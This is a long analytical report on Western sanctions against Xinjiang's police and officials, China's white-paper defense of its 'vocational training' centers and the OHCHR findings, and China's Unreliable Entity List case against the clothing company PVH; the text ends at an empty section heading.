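# China's official defense of policing in Xinjiang and its response to foreign sanctions

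## The sanctions on Xinjiang's police and Beijing's first replies

Xinjiang is a region in northwest China, home to the Uyghurs, a Turkic and mostly Muslim people, and to smaller groups such as the Kazakhs and Kyrgyz. Since 2019 the United States, later joined by the European Union, Britain and Canada, has sanctioned police bodies and officials there over the mass detention and surveillance of these minorities. The Chinese government rejects the charge and defends its policing as lawful counter-terrorism and "vocational training", mainly in white papers, policy statements from its State Council Information Office. It has also created laws and lists to punish foreigners who criticize it or take part in sanctions or boycotts.

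The dispute centers on the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau (XPSB), also translated as Public Security Department, the regional government's police authority. *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials*, a U.S. Treasury press release of July 9, 2020, contains the fullest American accusation against it. According to the Treasury, the bureau has used mass detention and surveillance against Uyghurs and other minorities since at least late 2016. It runs the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a computer system that holds biometric records on millions of Uyghurs and tracks where people go, whom they deal with and what they read. The system uses this data to flag possible threats, and police reportedly send some of those people to camps indefinitely, without charge or trial. The Treasury cited press reports that more than one million Muslims had been held in the camps since 2017.

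### The designations of 2019 to 2021

The first designation (a formal listing for sanctions or trade restrictions) came on October 7, 2019, when the US Commerce Department announced that it would add 28 Chinese bodies to its Entity List. Foreign parties on this list may not receive US-regulated goods and technology without a license. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), took effect two days later. Twenty of the 28 are police bodies: the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau (XPSB), 18 of its municipal and county bureaus, and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight are technology companies, most of them in surveillance: Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu, Meiya Pico and Yixin.

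The US cited section 744.11(b) of its export regulations, which lets a committee of officials from several departments list anyone it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. The target need not have broken any American law. The committee found that the police bodies were "engaging in" such activities and that the companies were "enabling" them. According to *The United States Blacklisted 28 Chinese Entities over Repression of Muslim Minorities*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, this was the first time human rights had explicitly been the foreign policy interest behind an Entity List entry.

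In July 2020 the U.S. Treasury went further and imposed financial sanctions on the XPSB, under an executive order that implements the Global Magnitsky Human Rights Accountability Act. It also sanctioned the bureau's director, Wang Mingshan, its former party secretary, Huo Liujun, and two more senior officials: Chen Quanguo, the Communist Party secretary of Xinjiang, and Zhu Hailun, who had headed the party committee in charge of security there. At the end of that month, a second Treasury release, *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials*, announced sanctions on the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC), a state organization with its own towns, businesses and police, and on two of its officials.

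US allies joined the sanctions on March 22, 2021. That day the US Treasury sanctioned Chen Mingguo, by then director of the XPSB, and Wang Junzheng, party secretary of the XPCC, while the EU, Britain and Canada imposed similar sanctions on these two and others, according to the law firm Willkie (2021). Britain also froze the assets of the XPCC's police force, according to a copy of its sanctions entry titled *Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps Public Security Bureau*. That December the U.S. Treasury (2021) sanctioned the heads of the regional government, Shohrat Zakir and his acting successor Erken Tuniyaz.

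### What the listings forbid

Under the Entity List entry, nobody may send the XPSB anything covered by the US export regulations without a license, and the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes it will refuse one. It reviews a few goods case by case, including consumer products that protect against chemical or biological agents. The license requirement also applies to resellers in third countries and to transfers between parties inside China. CSIS notes that US companies typically cannot even provide software updates for equipment that a listed body already owns. But the entry does not stop anyone from buying from the XPSB, paying it or holding its money.

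A Treasury listing freezes any XPSB property that is in the United States or held by US persons, along with the property of any entity in which the bureau owns half or more. It also generally forbids US persons to give the bureau funds, goods or services, or to receive any from it. On paper, this is much harsher than the 2019 listing. As soon as that listing came out, Julian Ku, a law professor at Hofstra University, called it the first concrete action by any government against China over Xinjiang, though milder than Magnitsky sanctions would be, in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech champions denounce US blacklisting*.

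For a police force, though, an export ban may well matter more than an asset freeze. A regional police bureau in inland China has little reason to keep property in America, so a freeze probably has little effect on it. The officials have more to lose from a freeze because, as individuals, they might want a foreign bank account. But the bureau does need equipment, which an export ban targets.

The eight company listings probably matter more to the XPSB than the bureau's own listing, because Chinese police can buy cameras and software from Chinese firms, but those firms need American parts. Hikvision bought chips from the US company Nvidia for the artificial intelligence features of its surveillance cameras, the South China Morning Post reported. CSIS expected the loss of chips to hurt some of the companies, at least in the short term. But iFlytek said its daily operations would not suffer,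 and Meiya Pico said most of its suppliers were domestic, according to *China refutes U.S. entities blacklist over so-called abuse in Xinjiang* (2019), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Both companies had shareholders to reassure, and both saw their shares fall that day. These reports don't show whether the police ever ran short of anything.

Another American law, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 (UFLPA), restricts imports rather than exports. It presumes that goods from Xinjiang or from listed companies involve forced labor, and bars their import unless the importer proves otherwise. The UFLPA also has its own "Entity List", which the U.S. Department of Homeland Security (2023), chair of the task force in charge, describes as a combination of four lists required by the act. One of the four identifies entities that work with the Xinjiang government to recruit or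 move forced labor, or members of the persecuted groups, out of the region. The UFLPA list restricts only sales to America and the Commerce list only purchases from it, though other measures may also apply to a listed entity. Additions to the UFLPA list provoked Beijing's countermeasures of August 2026.

### The replies of October 8 and 9, 2019

Beijing answered the Entity List action within a day. At a briefing on October 8, foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang said Xinjiang was purely an internal affair and had no "human rights issue", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop interfering in internal affairs* (2019). He called the American accusations excuses for interference. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) complained that the United States kept imposing unilateral sanctions on Chinese bodies under its domestic laws. It demanded that Washington take the 28 bodies off the list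 "as soon as possible" and promised "all necessary measures" to protect China's interests.

On October 9 China's Counter-Terrorism Office added a more practical complaint, which CGTN also carried. The office said Washington had seriously damaged law enforcement cooperation between the two countries by listing the XPSB and the XPCC's police. This complaint drew little notice compared with the talk of sovereignty, but it turned out to be the one China had some leverage to press.

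China hinted only vaguely at retaliation. Asked on October 8 whether China would hit back, Geng told reporters to "stay tuned". By the next day the US State Department had announced visa restrictions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang, and reporters pressed him again. He promised "firm and strong measures" but named none, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on October 9, 2019*. Asked about China's own planned blacklist, the Unreliable Entity List, he said it was going through internal procedures and would be public soon. He also confirmed that Vice Premier Liu He would go ahead with that week's trade talks, and said he hoped the two sides would meet halfway. Washington denied any link between its blacklist of 28 Chinese firms and the talks, according to DW's *US blacklists 28 Chinese firms over Xinjiang 'rights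 abuses'* (2019). Both governments kept Xinjiang separate from trade that week, at least in public. China's counter-sanctions over Xinjiang came only in 2020 and 2021.

#### The factual denial

Geng's statements run two arguments together, a denial of the facts and a claim about sovereignty, and it helps to pull them apart.

Geng called the human rights issue "actually non-existent". He defended China's "counter-terrorism and de-radicalization measures" as consistent with Chinese law and international practice. According to CGTN's report, these measures include what Beijing calls vocational education and training centers and critics call internment or re-education camps. Geng did not deny that the centers existed, so the dispute is over what happens inside them and whether people can leave. He said that Xinjiang's 25 million people widely supported the measures, but he gave no evidence for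 this and did not say how many people the centers held.

The United States did not publish much evidence that week either. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited "specific and articulable facts" but did not set them out. It concluded that the 28 bodies had been implicated in "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance", then went on to the licensing rules. The two governments' statements of October 2019 therefore gave readers little evidence for judging between them.

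The U.S. Treasury's July 2020 release is a better answer to Beijing's denial. It identifies the computer system and the officials in command, and it describes Zhu Hailun's policies for running the camps, which included preventing "escapes" and "abnormal deaths". Such policies are hard to reconcile with voluntary training. The Treasury also said that former detainees had reported deaths after torture and abuse by security officials. But much of the release relies on press reports and uses words like "reportedly", so testing Beijing's denial requires the underlying documents and testimony. Beijing sets out its own case in detail in the white papers.

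#### The sovereignty argument

The sovereignty argument does not depend on whether the allegations against the XPSB are true. Geng said on October 9 that any US restriction over Xinjiang, "no matter what pretext is used", gravely violates the basic norms of international relations. If he is right, the sanctions were wrongful even if every allegation is true. The argument depends on whether one state may penalize another's officials and agencies for how they treat people at home.

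The first of Washington's two answers is that it was controlling its own goods. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement that the listing would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations". This seems a strong defense of the core of the export ban. Barring an American company from selling a chip to the Urumqi police takes no decision away from Beijing, and China has no obvious right to the chip. The defense is weaker where the ban covers a non-American reseller or a transfer between two parties inside China. There the United States is regulating conduct in other countries, and MOFCOM's complaint about unilateral sanctions under domestic law has more force.

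The Treasury disputes that such abuse is an internal matter. In the December 2017 executive order behind the 2020 sanctions, the president found that human rights abuse and corruption abroad had become grave enough to threaten "the stability of international political and economic systems". But that finding was about the world in general, and the Treasury did not explain how detention in Xinjiang unsettles other countries. A stronger argument for the asset freeze would have been that the United States has authority over its own territory and citizens, since the freeze applies to property in the United States and restricts what US persons may do.

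Beijing also objected to foreign actions that, unlike the sanctions, froze no assets and blocked no exports. At the same October 9 briefing, a reporter asked about Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur academic serving a life sentence for separatism, whom members of the European Parliament had nominated for a human rights prize. Geng called the nomination support for a criminal and urged the parliament to withdraw it, the same demand Beijing made about the sanctions.

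### Who is still listed, and who came off

The demand to delist the XPSB has failed. *Part 744—Control Policy*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, still listed the bureau on July 13, 2026, along with the XPCC's police and the Police College. The presumption of denial remained, with one exception added in 2020 for items needed to detect, identify and treat infectious disease. The Treasury sanctions on the XPSB were also in force in May 2026, according to AI Analytics' *Xinjiang Public Security Bureau*, a copy of the official entry. Britain still listed the XPCC's police in August 2025, according to Lursoft's *Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps Public Security Bureau*, a copy of the British entry.

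A quiet removal from the Entity List since July 2026 is unlikely, because the committee that controls the list adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, and Washington was still adding Chinese companies to the UFLPA list in late October 2026. China responded to those additions with two arguments that had barely changed in seven years. MOFCOM said there is no forced labor in China (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. blacklisting of Chinese firms*, 2026), and the foreign ministry again told the United States to stay out of China's internal affairs (Ma, *China opposes US blacklisting of three Chinese firms*, 2026).

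The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023) took one Chinese police body, the Institute of Forensic Science, off the Entity List, effective November 16, 2023. The institute belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry in Beijing, and Washington had listed it in mid-2020 over abuses in Xinjiang. The bureau gave no reason in the rule beyond a removal proposal and the committee's review.

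State Department spokesman Matt Miller explained the delisting the same day, saying the listing had been "a barrier to achieving cooperation" against trafficking in precursor chemicals used to make the synthetic opioid fentanyl (Ching, 2023, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*). Beijing had already linked the two issues in 2022, when Qin Gang, then China's ambassador in Washington, called it "shocking" that the United States would sanction the institute while asking for help on fentanyl (Reuters, 2023, *Biden removes sanctions from Chinese institute in push for fentanyl help*). In an August 2023 letter, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) objected to reports that Chinese officials had made delisting a precondition for any joint work on narcotics.

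In return, the United States got renewed cooperation. The South China Morning Post's *US-China relations* reports that the two presidents agreed on a working group for their law enforcement officials to cooperate against drugs, and that China warned its companies about selling fentanyl precursors and equipment. Matthew Axelrod, a Commerce Department official, later told Congress that China had been "not willing" to cooperate until the institute came off the list. He said there had since been "concrete actions" and some companies had stopped operating, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis*. As described, these gains were real but modest. Four Republican senators thought it a bad bargain and asked for the institute to go back on the list, arguing that its removal would embolden Beijing, according to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's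 *Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab* (2023).

Miller gave fentanyl as the reason. He did not say that the institute had been innocent, or that Xinjiang was none of Washington's business. The threat to let police cooperation suffer, which the Counter-Terrorism Office had made in outline in October 2019, worked for a national institute whose ministry could offer help against a drug that was killing Americans. The XPSB is a regional force and has nothing obviously comparable to offer in exchange.

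## The white papers: counter-terrorism and "vocational training"

Beijing began defending the centers more than a year before Washington listed the XPSB. In August 2018, a UN committee on racial discrimination questioned China about reports of mass detention. Hu Lianhe, a Chinese official, replied that Xinjiang had no "re-education centers", according to Scroll.in's *China refutes UN panel's concerns about arbitrary detention of Uyghur Muslims*. China told the committee, however, that it had vocational training centers for people who had committed minor offenses. In 2019, the State Council Information Office expanded this answer into a full defense in white papers published in March, July and August. All three preceded the October 2019 listing, so they address accusations of abuse rather than sanctions.

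The July paper, *Historical Matters Concerning Xinjiang*, presents Xinjiang as inseparable from China, according to the Xinjiang Documentation Project, an online collection of such documents. This bears on policing because Beijing calls separatism the "hotbed" of terrorism in the region. On that view, a claim to independence is itself a security problem. The March and August papers deal directly with policing and the centers.

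### The argument

The State Council Information Office's March 2019 white paper, *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang*, says that separatists, terrorists and extremists launched thousands of attacks in Xinjiang from 1990 to the end of 2016, killing large numbers of civilians and hundreds of police officers. Beijing argues that punishing attackers afterwards is not enough, because extremism spreads among people with little Chinese, little knowledge of the law and poor job prospects. It says the state should therefore step in before they commit serious crimes and teach them Chinese, the law, job skills and the dangers of extremism.

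Beijing also argues that Chinese law authorizes centers for this purpose, and it describes three routes into them. The police send people whose part in terrorism or extremism was too slight to be a crime. Prosecutors may drop charges against people who posed a real danger but did no harm, if they confess, repent and agree to training. Courts send convicts who have served their sentences but still seem dangerous. *Vocational Education and Training in Xinjiang*, published by China's State Council Information Office in August 2019, states that trainees keep their rights: they go home regularly, can ask for leave and can write letters. As proof of success, Beijing says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since the end of 2016.

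According to the March paper, the authorities had broken up 1,588 "violent and terrorist gangs", arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices since 2014. They had also punished 30,645 people in 4,858 cases of unlawful religious activity, more than twice the number arrested as terrorists, and confiscated 345,229 copies of banned religious works. Neither paper gives the number of people in the centers.

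### The UN assessment and Beijing's response

The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), examined these claims in an assessment published on August 31, 2022. It used Chinese laws, official statistics, court decisions and the white papers, along with satellite images, leaked files and interviews with 40 people with first-hand knowledge. Of those interviewed, 26 said they had been detained or had worked in facilities in Xinjiang since 2016. OHCHR, which is not a court, concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations and that its arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and others "may constitute" crimes against humanity.

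The forty people OHCHR interviewed, most of them remotely, are not a representative sample, so their accounts can't show how common each abuse was. OHCHR accepts this for sexual violence, where it found the allegations credible but could not say how widespread the violence was. Its findings on the law and on prison sentences rest instead on China's own texts and statistics.

China's UN mission responded to the OHCHR assessment with a 131-page document, *Fight against Terrorism and Extremism in Xinjiang: Truth and Facts*, which OHCHR published alongside the assessment. The mission rejected every accusation and blamed "disinformation and lies fabricated by anti-China forces", according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*. Zhang (2022) reports in *UN's Xinjiang report 'coercive diplomacy'* that a mission spokesperson called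 the assessment "totally inconsistent" with conditions in Xinjiang and a tool of Western interests.

Xu Guixiang, a spokesman for the regional government, complained that OHCHR had deliberately ignored official information, according to China Services Info's *Xinjiang hits back over UN assessment*. The complaint is weak, because OHCHR cites the white papers throughout its assessment and sent Beijing a detailed request for data in March 2021 but got no formal response.

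### Terrorism, extremism and prevention

Xinjiang did have serious violence. The March paper describes about 30 incidents, most with dates, places and casualties. In May 2014, for instance, attackers drove into a street market in Urumqi and set off a bomb, killing 39 people. OHCHR also records deadly attacks in other Chinese cities, and international concern about Uyghurs fighting for armed groups in Afghanistan and Syria.

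The figure of "thousands" of attacks is harder to check. Beijing calls its statistics incomplete and uses the word "terrorist" loosely. The deadliest event on its list is the Urumqi riot of July 2009, in which 197 people died, and Beijing describes the rioters as "thousands of terrorists". China's 2022 response adds a detailed chronology of extremist activity, according to the Macau Daily Times' *Human rights*. But even a complete list of attacks wouldn't show that the people in the centers were connected to them.

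The state's power to detain people as a precaution depends on how it defines terrorism. China's Counterterrorism Law defines it as "propositions and actions" that use means such as violence or intimidation to cause social panic, endanger the public, attack people or property, or coerce state or international bodies. These can serve political, ideological or "other objectives". OHCHR objects that "propositions", "social panic" and "other objectives" have no clear limits, so the law could cover protest, dissent or ordinary religious activity.

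The definitions of extremism are more problematic. Xinjiang's De-extremification Regulation defines extremism fairly narrowly, as inciting hatred or discrimination and advocating violence, by distorting religion or by other means. But it also bans "extremification", meaning speech and actions influenced by extremism, and lists 15 main expressions of it. These include refusing radio and television, growing an "irregular" beard and undermining family planning policy. Local authorities had earlier handed out a list of 75 signs of religious extremism, including suddenly giving up drinking and smoking.

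Early intervention makes sense only if the warning signs predict violence. OHCHR found no indication that Beijing had evidence of such a link, and many of the listed signs are ordinary Muslim religious practices. In the August paper, Beijing appeals to the UN Plan of Action to Prevent Violent Extremism, but Chinese law consistently leaves out the word "violent". Xu rejected the charges of vague definitions and ethnic discrimination and said Xinjiang strictly prohibits discrimination, according to China Daily's *Accusations of ethnic discrimination, vague definition of terrorism not true*. A general ban on discrimination offers little protection if officials treat a beard as a warning sign.

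Beijing has a stronger argument when it points out that other countries also run deradicalization programs. The August paper describes several, some of them compulsory, without naming the countries. So compulsion alone does not make Xinjiang unusual. To complete the comparison, Beijing would have to show that those countries also put people in programs for their religious habits, and on a similar scale.

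### Were the centers lawful?

Xinjiang added the centers to its regional regulations on October 9, 2018, but OHCHR notes that the wave of referrals had begun in April 2017. For about 18 months, the authorities had no apparent legal basis for holding people there, except for convicts whom a court still considered dangerous. Some legal experts doubt that even the 2018 changes provided a sufficient basis, because under China's Legislation Law only the national legislature can authorize depriving people of their liberty.

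Officials seem to have tried to give the detentions a legal basis afterwards. Former detainees said officials held proceedings inside the centers, often after months of detention and without lawyers, and told them to choose their offenses from a list of 72 or 75. One man told OHCHR that he had to confess to a crime but didn't know which.

The August paper also contradicts itself about who belongs in the centers. It says the only criterion is whether a person "has been convicted of unlawful or criminal acts", but it also says people can enter on a police decision or after prosecutors drop a case, and neither involves a conviction in court. In 2022 Beijing still maintained that the training had been "in strict compliance with the laws", according to Al Jazeera's *UN, China present opposed reports on Uighurs in Xinjiang*, but for most trainees that could be true only from October 2018, if at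 all.

### Schools or detention?

Beijing's 2022 response calls the centers "schools in nature" and denies that they were detention camps. But none of the former detainees OHCHR interviewed had been able to leave or to visit home. They generally stayed between two and 18 months, and nobody told them at the start how long they would be there. About half had occasional, closely monitored visits or phone calls with a relative, and the rest had no contact with their families. Two-thirds reported treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment, in the centers or on the way to them. Some described being beaten with electric batons while strapped into a "tiger chair", a device that holds a person by the hands and feet.

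Even by the August paper's account, trainees had little freedom to refuse, because willingness to train was a condition for avoiding prosecution and the alternative may have been prison. OHCHR concluded that what Beijing called training centers deprived people of their liberty.

Leaked internal files support the conclusion that people in the centers were not free to leave. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, which include an operating manual for the centers. The manual requires staff to maintain "strict secrecy" and never allow escapes, though it also forbids police to carry guns into the student area. The Xinjiang Police Files, published in May 2022, contain photographs of people in shackles and hoods beside armed guards. They also include internal orders that reportedly allow guards to shoot to kill during an escape.

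A third leak, the Karakax List, gives the reasons 311 people in one district ended up in the centers, including wearing a veil or a beard, having too many children, and applying for a passport without then leaving the country. OHCHR judged the list highly likely to be authentic. It could not verify every leaked document, so it used these documents only where other sources supported them.

Beijing relies on visitors' accounts to defend the centers. According to the August paper, nearly 1,000 people, including diplomats and journalists, had visited Xinjiang since the end of 2018, and many had approved of the centers. It quotes an American magazine writer who met trainees and concluded that "you can't fake happiness". One former detainee told OHCHR that before a foreign delegation arrived, staff told the detainees to say that everything was fine and that they went home every night. Since the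 hosts arranged the visits and the trainees could not speak freely, the visitors' impressions are poor evidence of conditions in the centers.

### How many people?

China has never published a figure for how many people were in the centers. It told the UN that it could not give one because people were "continuously coming and going", but any school or prison can count the people it holds on a given day.

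Researchers have estimated that in 2017 and 2018 the authorities held 10 to 20 percent of ethnic minority adults in some form of detention in certain counties and townships of the region. Spreadsheets in the Xinjiang Police Files indicate a rate of just over 12 percent in Konasheher County. OHCHR would not endorse any total for the region but concluded that the centers had held "a substantial proportion" of the Uyghur and other mainly Muslim population.

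*Employment and Labor Rights in Xinjiang*, a white paper Beijing published in September 2020, reported that the region had trained an average of 1.29 million workers a year from 2014 to 2019. The figure covers job training for urban and rural workers in general and is not a count of detainees. The period also begins three years before the wave of referrals to the centers. The total may include some trainees from the centers, but the paper's figure doesn't list them separately. Multiplying the average by six would not give the number of people trained, because the same person could attend courses in several years.

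### Did the centers stop the attacks?

The last attack the March paper describes took place on December 28, 2016, when four men set off a bomb at a county government compound in Hotan. The mass referrals began about four months later. If Beijing's record is complete, the timing fits its claim that the centers brought peace.

But attacks seem to have peaked before the centers filled up. The paper describes six from 2014, one from 2015 and one from 2016, though the government picked these examples and they are not a full count. Beijing launched its "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in May 2014, and police checkpoints spread across the region from at least 2016.

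The courts were also sending far more people to prison. According to official statistics cited by OHCHR, sentences of five years or more, including life and death sentences, rose from 8,136 in 2016 to 86,655 in 2017, or 87 percent of all sentences that year. OHCHR could not tell how many were for terrorism or extremism. Because these measures overlapped, the lack of attacks does not show how much the centers contributed. Comparing districts that sent many people to the centers with similar districts that sent few might help isolate their effect, but Beijing has not released the data needed.

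Detention on this scale may well have prevented some attacks, because people in custody can't carry them out. But that would be a result of detaining people, which Beijing denies doing, rather than of classes in law and job skills. Preventing some attacks also would not show that holding so many people was necessary. The Soufan Center's *Making Sense of China's Counterterrorism White Paper*, an analysis of the March paper, judged the camps counterproductive in the long term.

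In the March paper, Beijing also offered as evidence of calm that criminal cases had "fallen significantly". But by the government's own figures, Xinjiang's courts accepted 74,300 criminal cases in 2018, 25 percent above the average of the previous five years. Beijing may have meant crimes reported to the police, or a fall from an earlier peak, but it did not explain.

### What the papers leave out about the police

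The March and August papers say that police investigate suspects and can send people to the centers without a trial. Neither paper mentions mass surveillance or the collection of personal data, which are central to the American case against the XPSB. They also omit the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police computer system that the United States singled out.

This is a large omission, because the system helped the police decide whom to detain. It collects data even from gas stations, and buying more gas than usual can count as suspicious, according to Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022). Human Rights Watch says the system also works with some checkpoints to restrict people's movements, depending on how much of a threat the authorities consider them. Some people may not leave their registered area, while others may not enter public places.

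In its 2022 response, according to Al Jazeera, Beijing said that security cameras in public places were normal international practice and did not target any ethnic group, and it accused its critics of "naked double standards" because America and Britain also use such cameras. This is a reasonable defense of cameras, but the more serious charge is that the police combine many kinds of personal data and use it to decide whom to detain.

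The head of Xinjiang's public security department was one of five speakers in Geneva who spent nearly two hours listing what they saw as errors in the UN assessment before taking three questions, according to the Manila Bulletin's *China steps up offensive at UN to tell Xinjiang truth*.

The Xinjiang Police Files include a frank police statement about prison overcrowding, and the white papers contain nothing comparable. In a June 2018 speech, Zhao Kezhi, then China's minister of public security, reportedly spoke of a "serious problem of excess detentions" in the region's prisons, meaning that they held more people than they had room for. He expected building projects to add 57,300 places by the end of that year.

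### From "graduation" to the later papers

In August 2019 Beijing reported that most trainees had graduated. On December 9, two weeks after the China Cables came out, Shohrat Zakir, the head of the regional government, announced that they "have all graduated". Beijing has since maintained that the centers are closed. OHCHR could not confirm this because it lacked official information and access. It warned that the laws behind the centers remained in place, so the authorities could use them again.

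Graduation does not mean that everyone went home. OHCHR saw a shift from the centers to formal imprisonment. In April 2021 Chinese officials said they had checked 12,050 entries in a database of people whose relatives were looking for them. They dismissed 1,342 as invented and confirmed that the other 10,708 people existed. Of these, they said, 3,244 were serving sentences or had received them, 238 had died, 264 lived abroad and the rest were "living a normal life". The officials published neither names nor court judgments, so families could not check these claims.

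After the government said the centers were empty, the white papers addressed other accusations. The September 2020 paper covers employment and labor rights, and one from September 2021 covers population, at a time when critics accused Beijing of forced labor and coercive birth control. *Respecting and Protecting the Rights of All Ethnic Groups in Xinjiang* (2021), which China's State Council Information Office published between those two, repeated that there had been no terrorist incident since 2016.

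A white paper of January 2024 covered China's counter-terrorism law, and another of September 2025 covered the governing of Xinjiang as a whole. Beijing says the vocational training centers are gone, so it no longer has to defend them as a permanent institution, which was always going to be hard. It still has to defend the law, because the law's broad definitions still determine whom the police treat as a threat.

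## The Unreliable Entity List and the case against PVH

A company on MOFCOM's Unreliable Entity List (UEL) can lose the right to trade with China, invest there or send staff there. This makes the list harder for foreign companies to ignore than a white paper, which they can disregard without penalty.

Beijing first announced the list on May 31, 2019, according to Tang (2020) in *Navigating Chinese Unreliable Entity List*. That was more than four months before Washington listed the Xinjiang police, and the list did not begin as a response to sanctions over Xinjiang. The law firm WilmerHale (2020) describes the announcement as a countermeasure to US export controls on Chinese companies, above all the telecoms company Huawei. MOFCOM did not issue the rules until September 19, 2020.

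MOFCOM (2020) denied that the rules were a response to American action against Huawei, WeChat and TikTok, and called them a normal step in legislative work that had begun in 2019. But that work began about two weeks after Washington put Huawei on the US Entity List, so the denial isn't very convincing. By September 2020, as WilmerHale noted at the time, Beijing could use the new rules in several disputes, including those over Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

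### The rules

MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) set out two grounds for listing a foreign company, organization or person. One is endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The other is cutting off normal transactions with a Chinese party, or discriminating against it, in a way that "violates normal market transaction principles" and causes serious damage. The rules do not define these principles or what counts as serious damage.

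A committee of several government departments, with its office at MOFCOM, makes the decisions. It can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint, and it must announce the investigation. Investigators may question people and copy documents, and the company may defend itself. But if the committee thinks the facts are clear, it can list a company without an investigation.

The committee can restrict or ban a listed company's trade with China and its investment there. It can also keep the company's staff out of the country, cancel their work and residence permits, impose a fine with no stated maximum, or take "other necessary measures". The committee can list a company without imposing any of these penalties. If it bans trade, a Chinese firm that badly needs to deal with the listed company can apply for permission.

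The committee may also give the company a deadline to change its conduct, and it withholds the penalties until then. If the company changes its conduct in time and undoes the consequences, the committee must remove it from the list. Otherwise the company can apply for removal at any time, but the committee decides whether to grant it. The rules do not provide for an appeal to a court.

For the list's first four years, China did not use it in disputes over cotton. China first added companies in February 2023, according to the Global Times' *PVH has been preliminarily determined to have engaged in inappropriate Xinjiang-related actions* (2025). By September 2024 it had listed five American companies, all defense manufacturers that supplied Taiwan, according to WilmerHale's *MOFCOM Initiates Investigation into PVH Group Under China’s Unreliable Entity List Regime*. It listed all five without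 a public investigation.

### From the H&M boycott to the PVH investigation

A foreign clothing company had already faced a backlash in China without being put on any list. In March 2021, two days after the joint Western sanctions, the Communist Youth League drew attention on social media to an old statement by the Swedish retailer H&M about avoiding Xinjiang cotton. Chinese online shops then removed H&M's clothes. WilmerHale says such informal actions caused "substantial reputational and commercial damage" to the targeted companies' business in China. However, H&M faced no formal case and had no official decision it could ask to have reversed.

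On September 24, 2024, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it was investigating PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, for discriminating against Xinjiang products. The ministry cited the Foreign Trade Law, the National Security Law and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. It gave PVH 30 days to explain its conduct over the previous three years, with evidence, and invited others to submit evidence too. According to WilmerHale, this was the ministry's first formal Unreliable Entity List investigation and the first time it had used the list against a company for no longer buying from Xinjiang.

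PVH replied in October and again in December, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to US regulators. On January 16, 2025, MOFCOM announced a preliminary finding that PVH had engaged in "inappropriate Xinjiang-related actions" and said it planned to consult the company again. On February 4, it put PVH on the list.

MOFCOM listed the American gene-sequencing company Illumina on the same day. *China adds two US firms to unreliable entity list* (Wang, 2025) reports that MOFCOM accused both companies of disrupting normal dealings with Chinese firms and discriminating against them, causing serious harm. This accusation repeats the wording of the rules. Wang's report doesn't mention Xinjiang, any Chinese firm that lost business, or any estimate of the damage. Unlike H&M, PVH had a chance to defend itself, but the announcement doesn't show how MOFCOM weighed the defense.

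New US tariffs on Chinese goods also took effect on February 4. MOFCOM had begun investigating PVH more than four months earlier, so the tariffs can't have prompted the case, but they may well explain why MOFCOM finished it that day and announced the result together with a case against Illumina, a gene-sequencing company. Illumina's offense is less clear. The law firm Debevoise suggests, in *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), that the company may have lobbied for American measures against China.

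### What the listing cost PVH

The two companies fared differently afterwards. On March 4, 2025, the day the United States raised its tariffs again, MOFCOM banned Illumina from exporting gene sequencers to China. It lifted the ban that November, after the two countries' presidents agreed on a trade truce. This timing makes the ban look like a bargaining chip in the tariff dispute.

MOFCOM had imposed no penalty on PVH by the spring of 2026, more than a year after the listing. PVH still names the listing as a risk in its annual report for the year to February 1, 2026. It says it doesn't know whether or when penalties will come, and warns that they could stop it from making or selling clothes in China or investing there.

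PVH's sales show no sign of a collapse like H&M's. Its worldwide revenue rose from $8.7 billion in 2024 to $9.0 billion in 2025, its first year on the list. In the first quarter of 2026, its Asia-Pacific revenue rose 10 percent from a year earlier, according to PVH (2026). Excluding exchange-rate changes, it rose 6 percent, and about four percentage points of that came from the timing of the Lunar New Year. In the second quarter, Asia-Pacific revenue grew 3 percent, or 1 percent excluding exchange-rate changes, and it was the only region to grow, according to Ragtrader's *PVH leans on Asia Pacific for growth in second quarter* (2026).

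This had weakened by the autumn. Retail Times' *PVH narrows decline with improvements coming from wholesale, says GlobalData* (2026) quoted an analyst who said that currency effects had made the third-quarter result in Asia-Pacific look better than it was, and that direct sales to shoppers had grown only in the Americas.

These figures are a rough guide because the region includes Australia and other markets besides China, and the 2026 growth rates compare with 2025, when PVH was already on the list. A modest loss of Chinese customers in 2025 would not show up in them. Still, China has clearly not shut PVH out of its market.

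MOFCOM has reasons to hold back. If it stopped PVH from manufacturing in China, Chinese factories would lose the orders, and other foreign investors would notice. An unused penalty does China much less harm, and PVH still has to worry about it.

### Discrimination or obeying the law?

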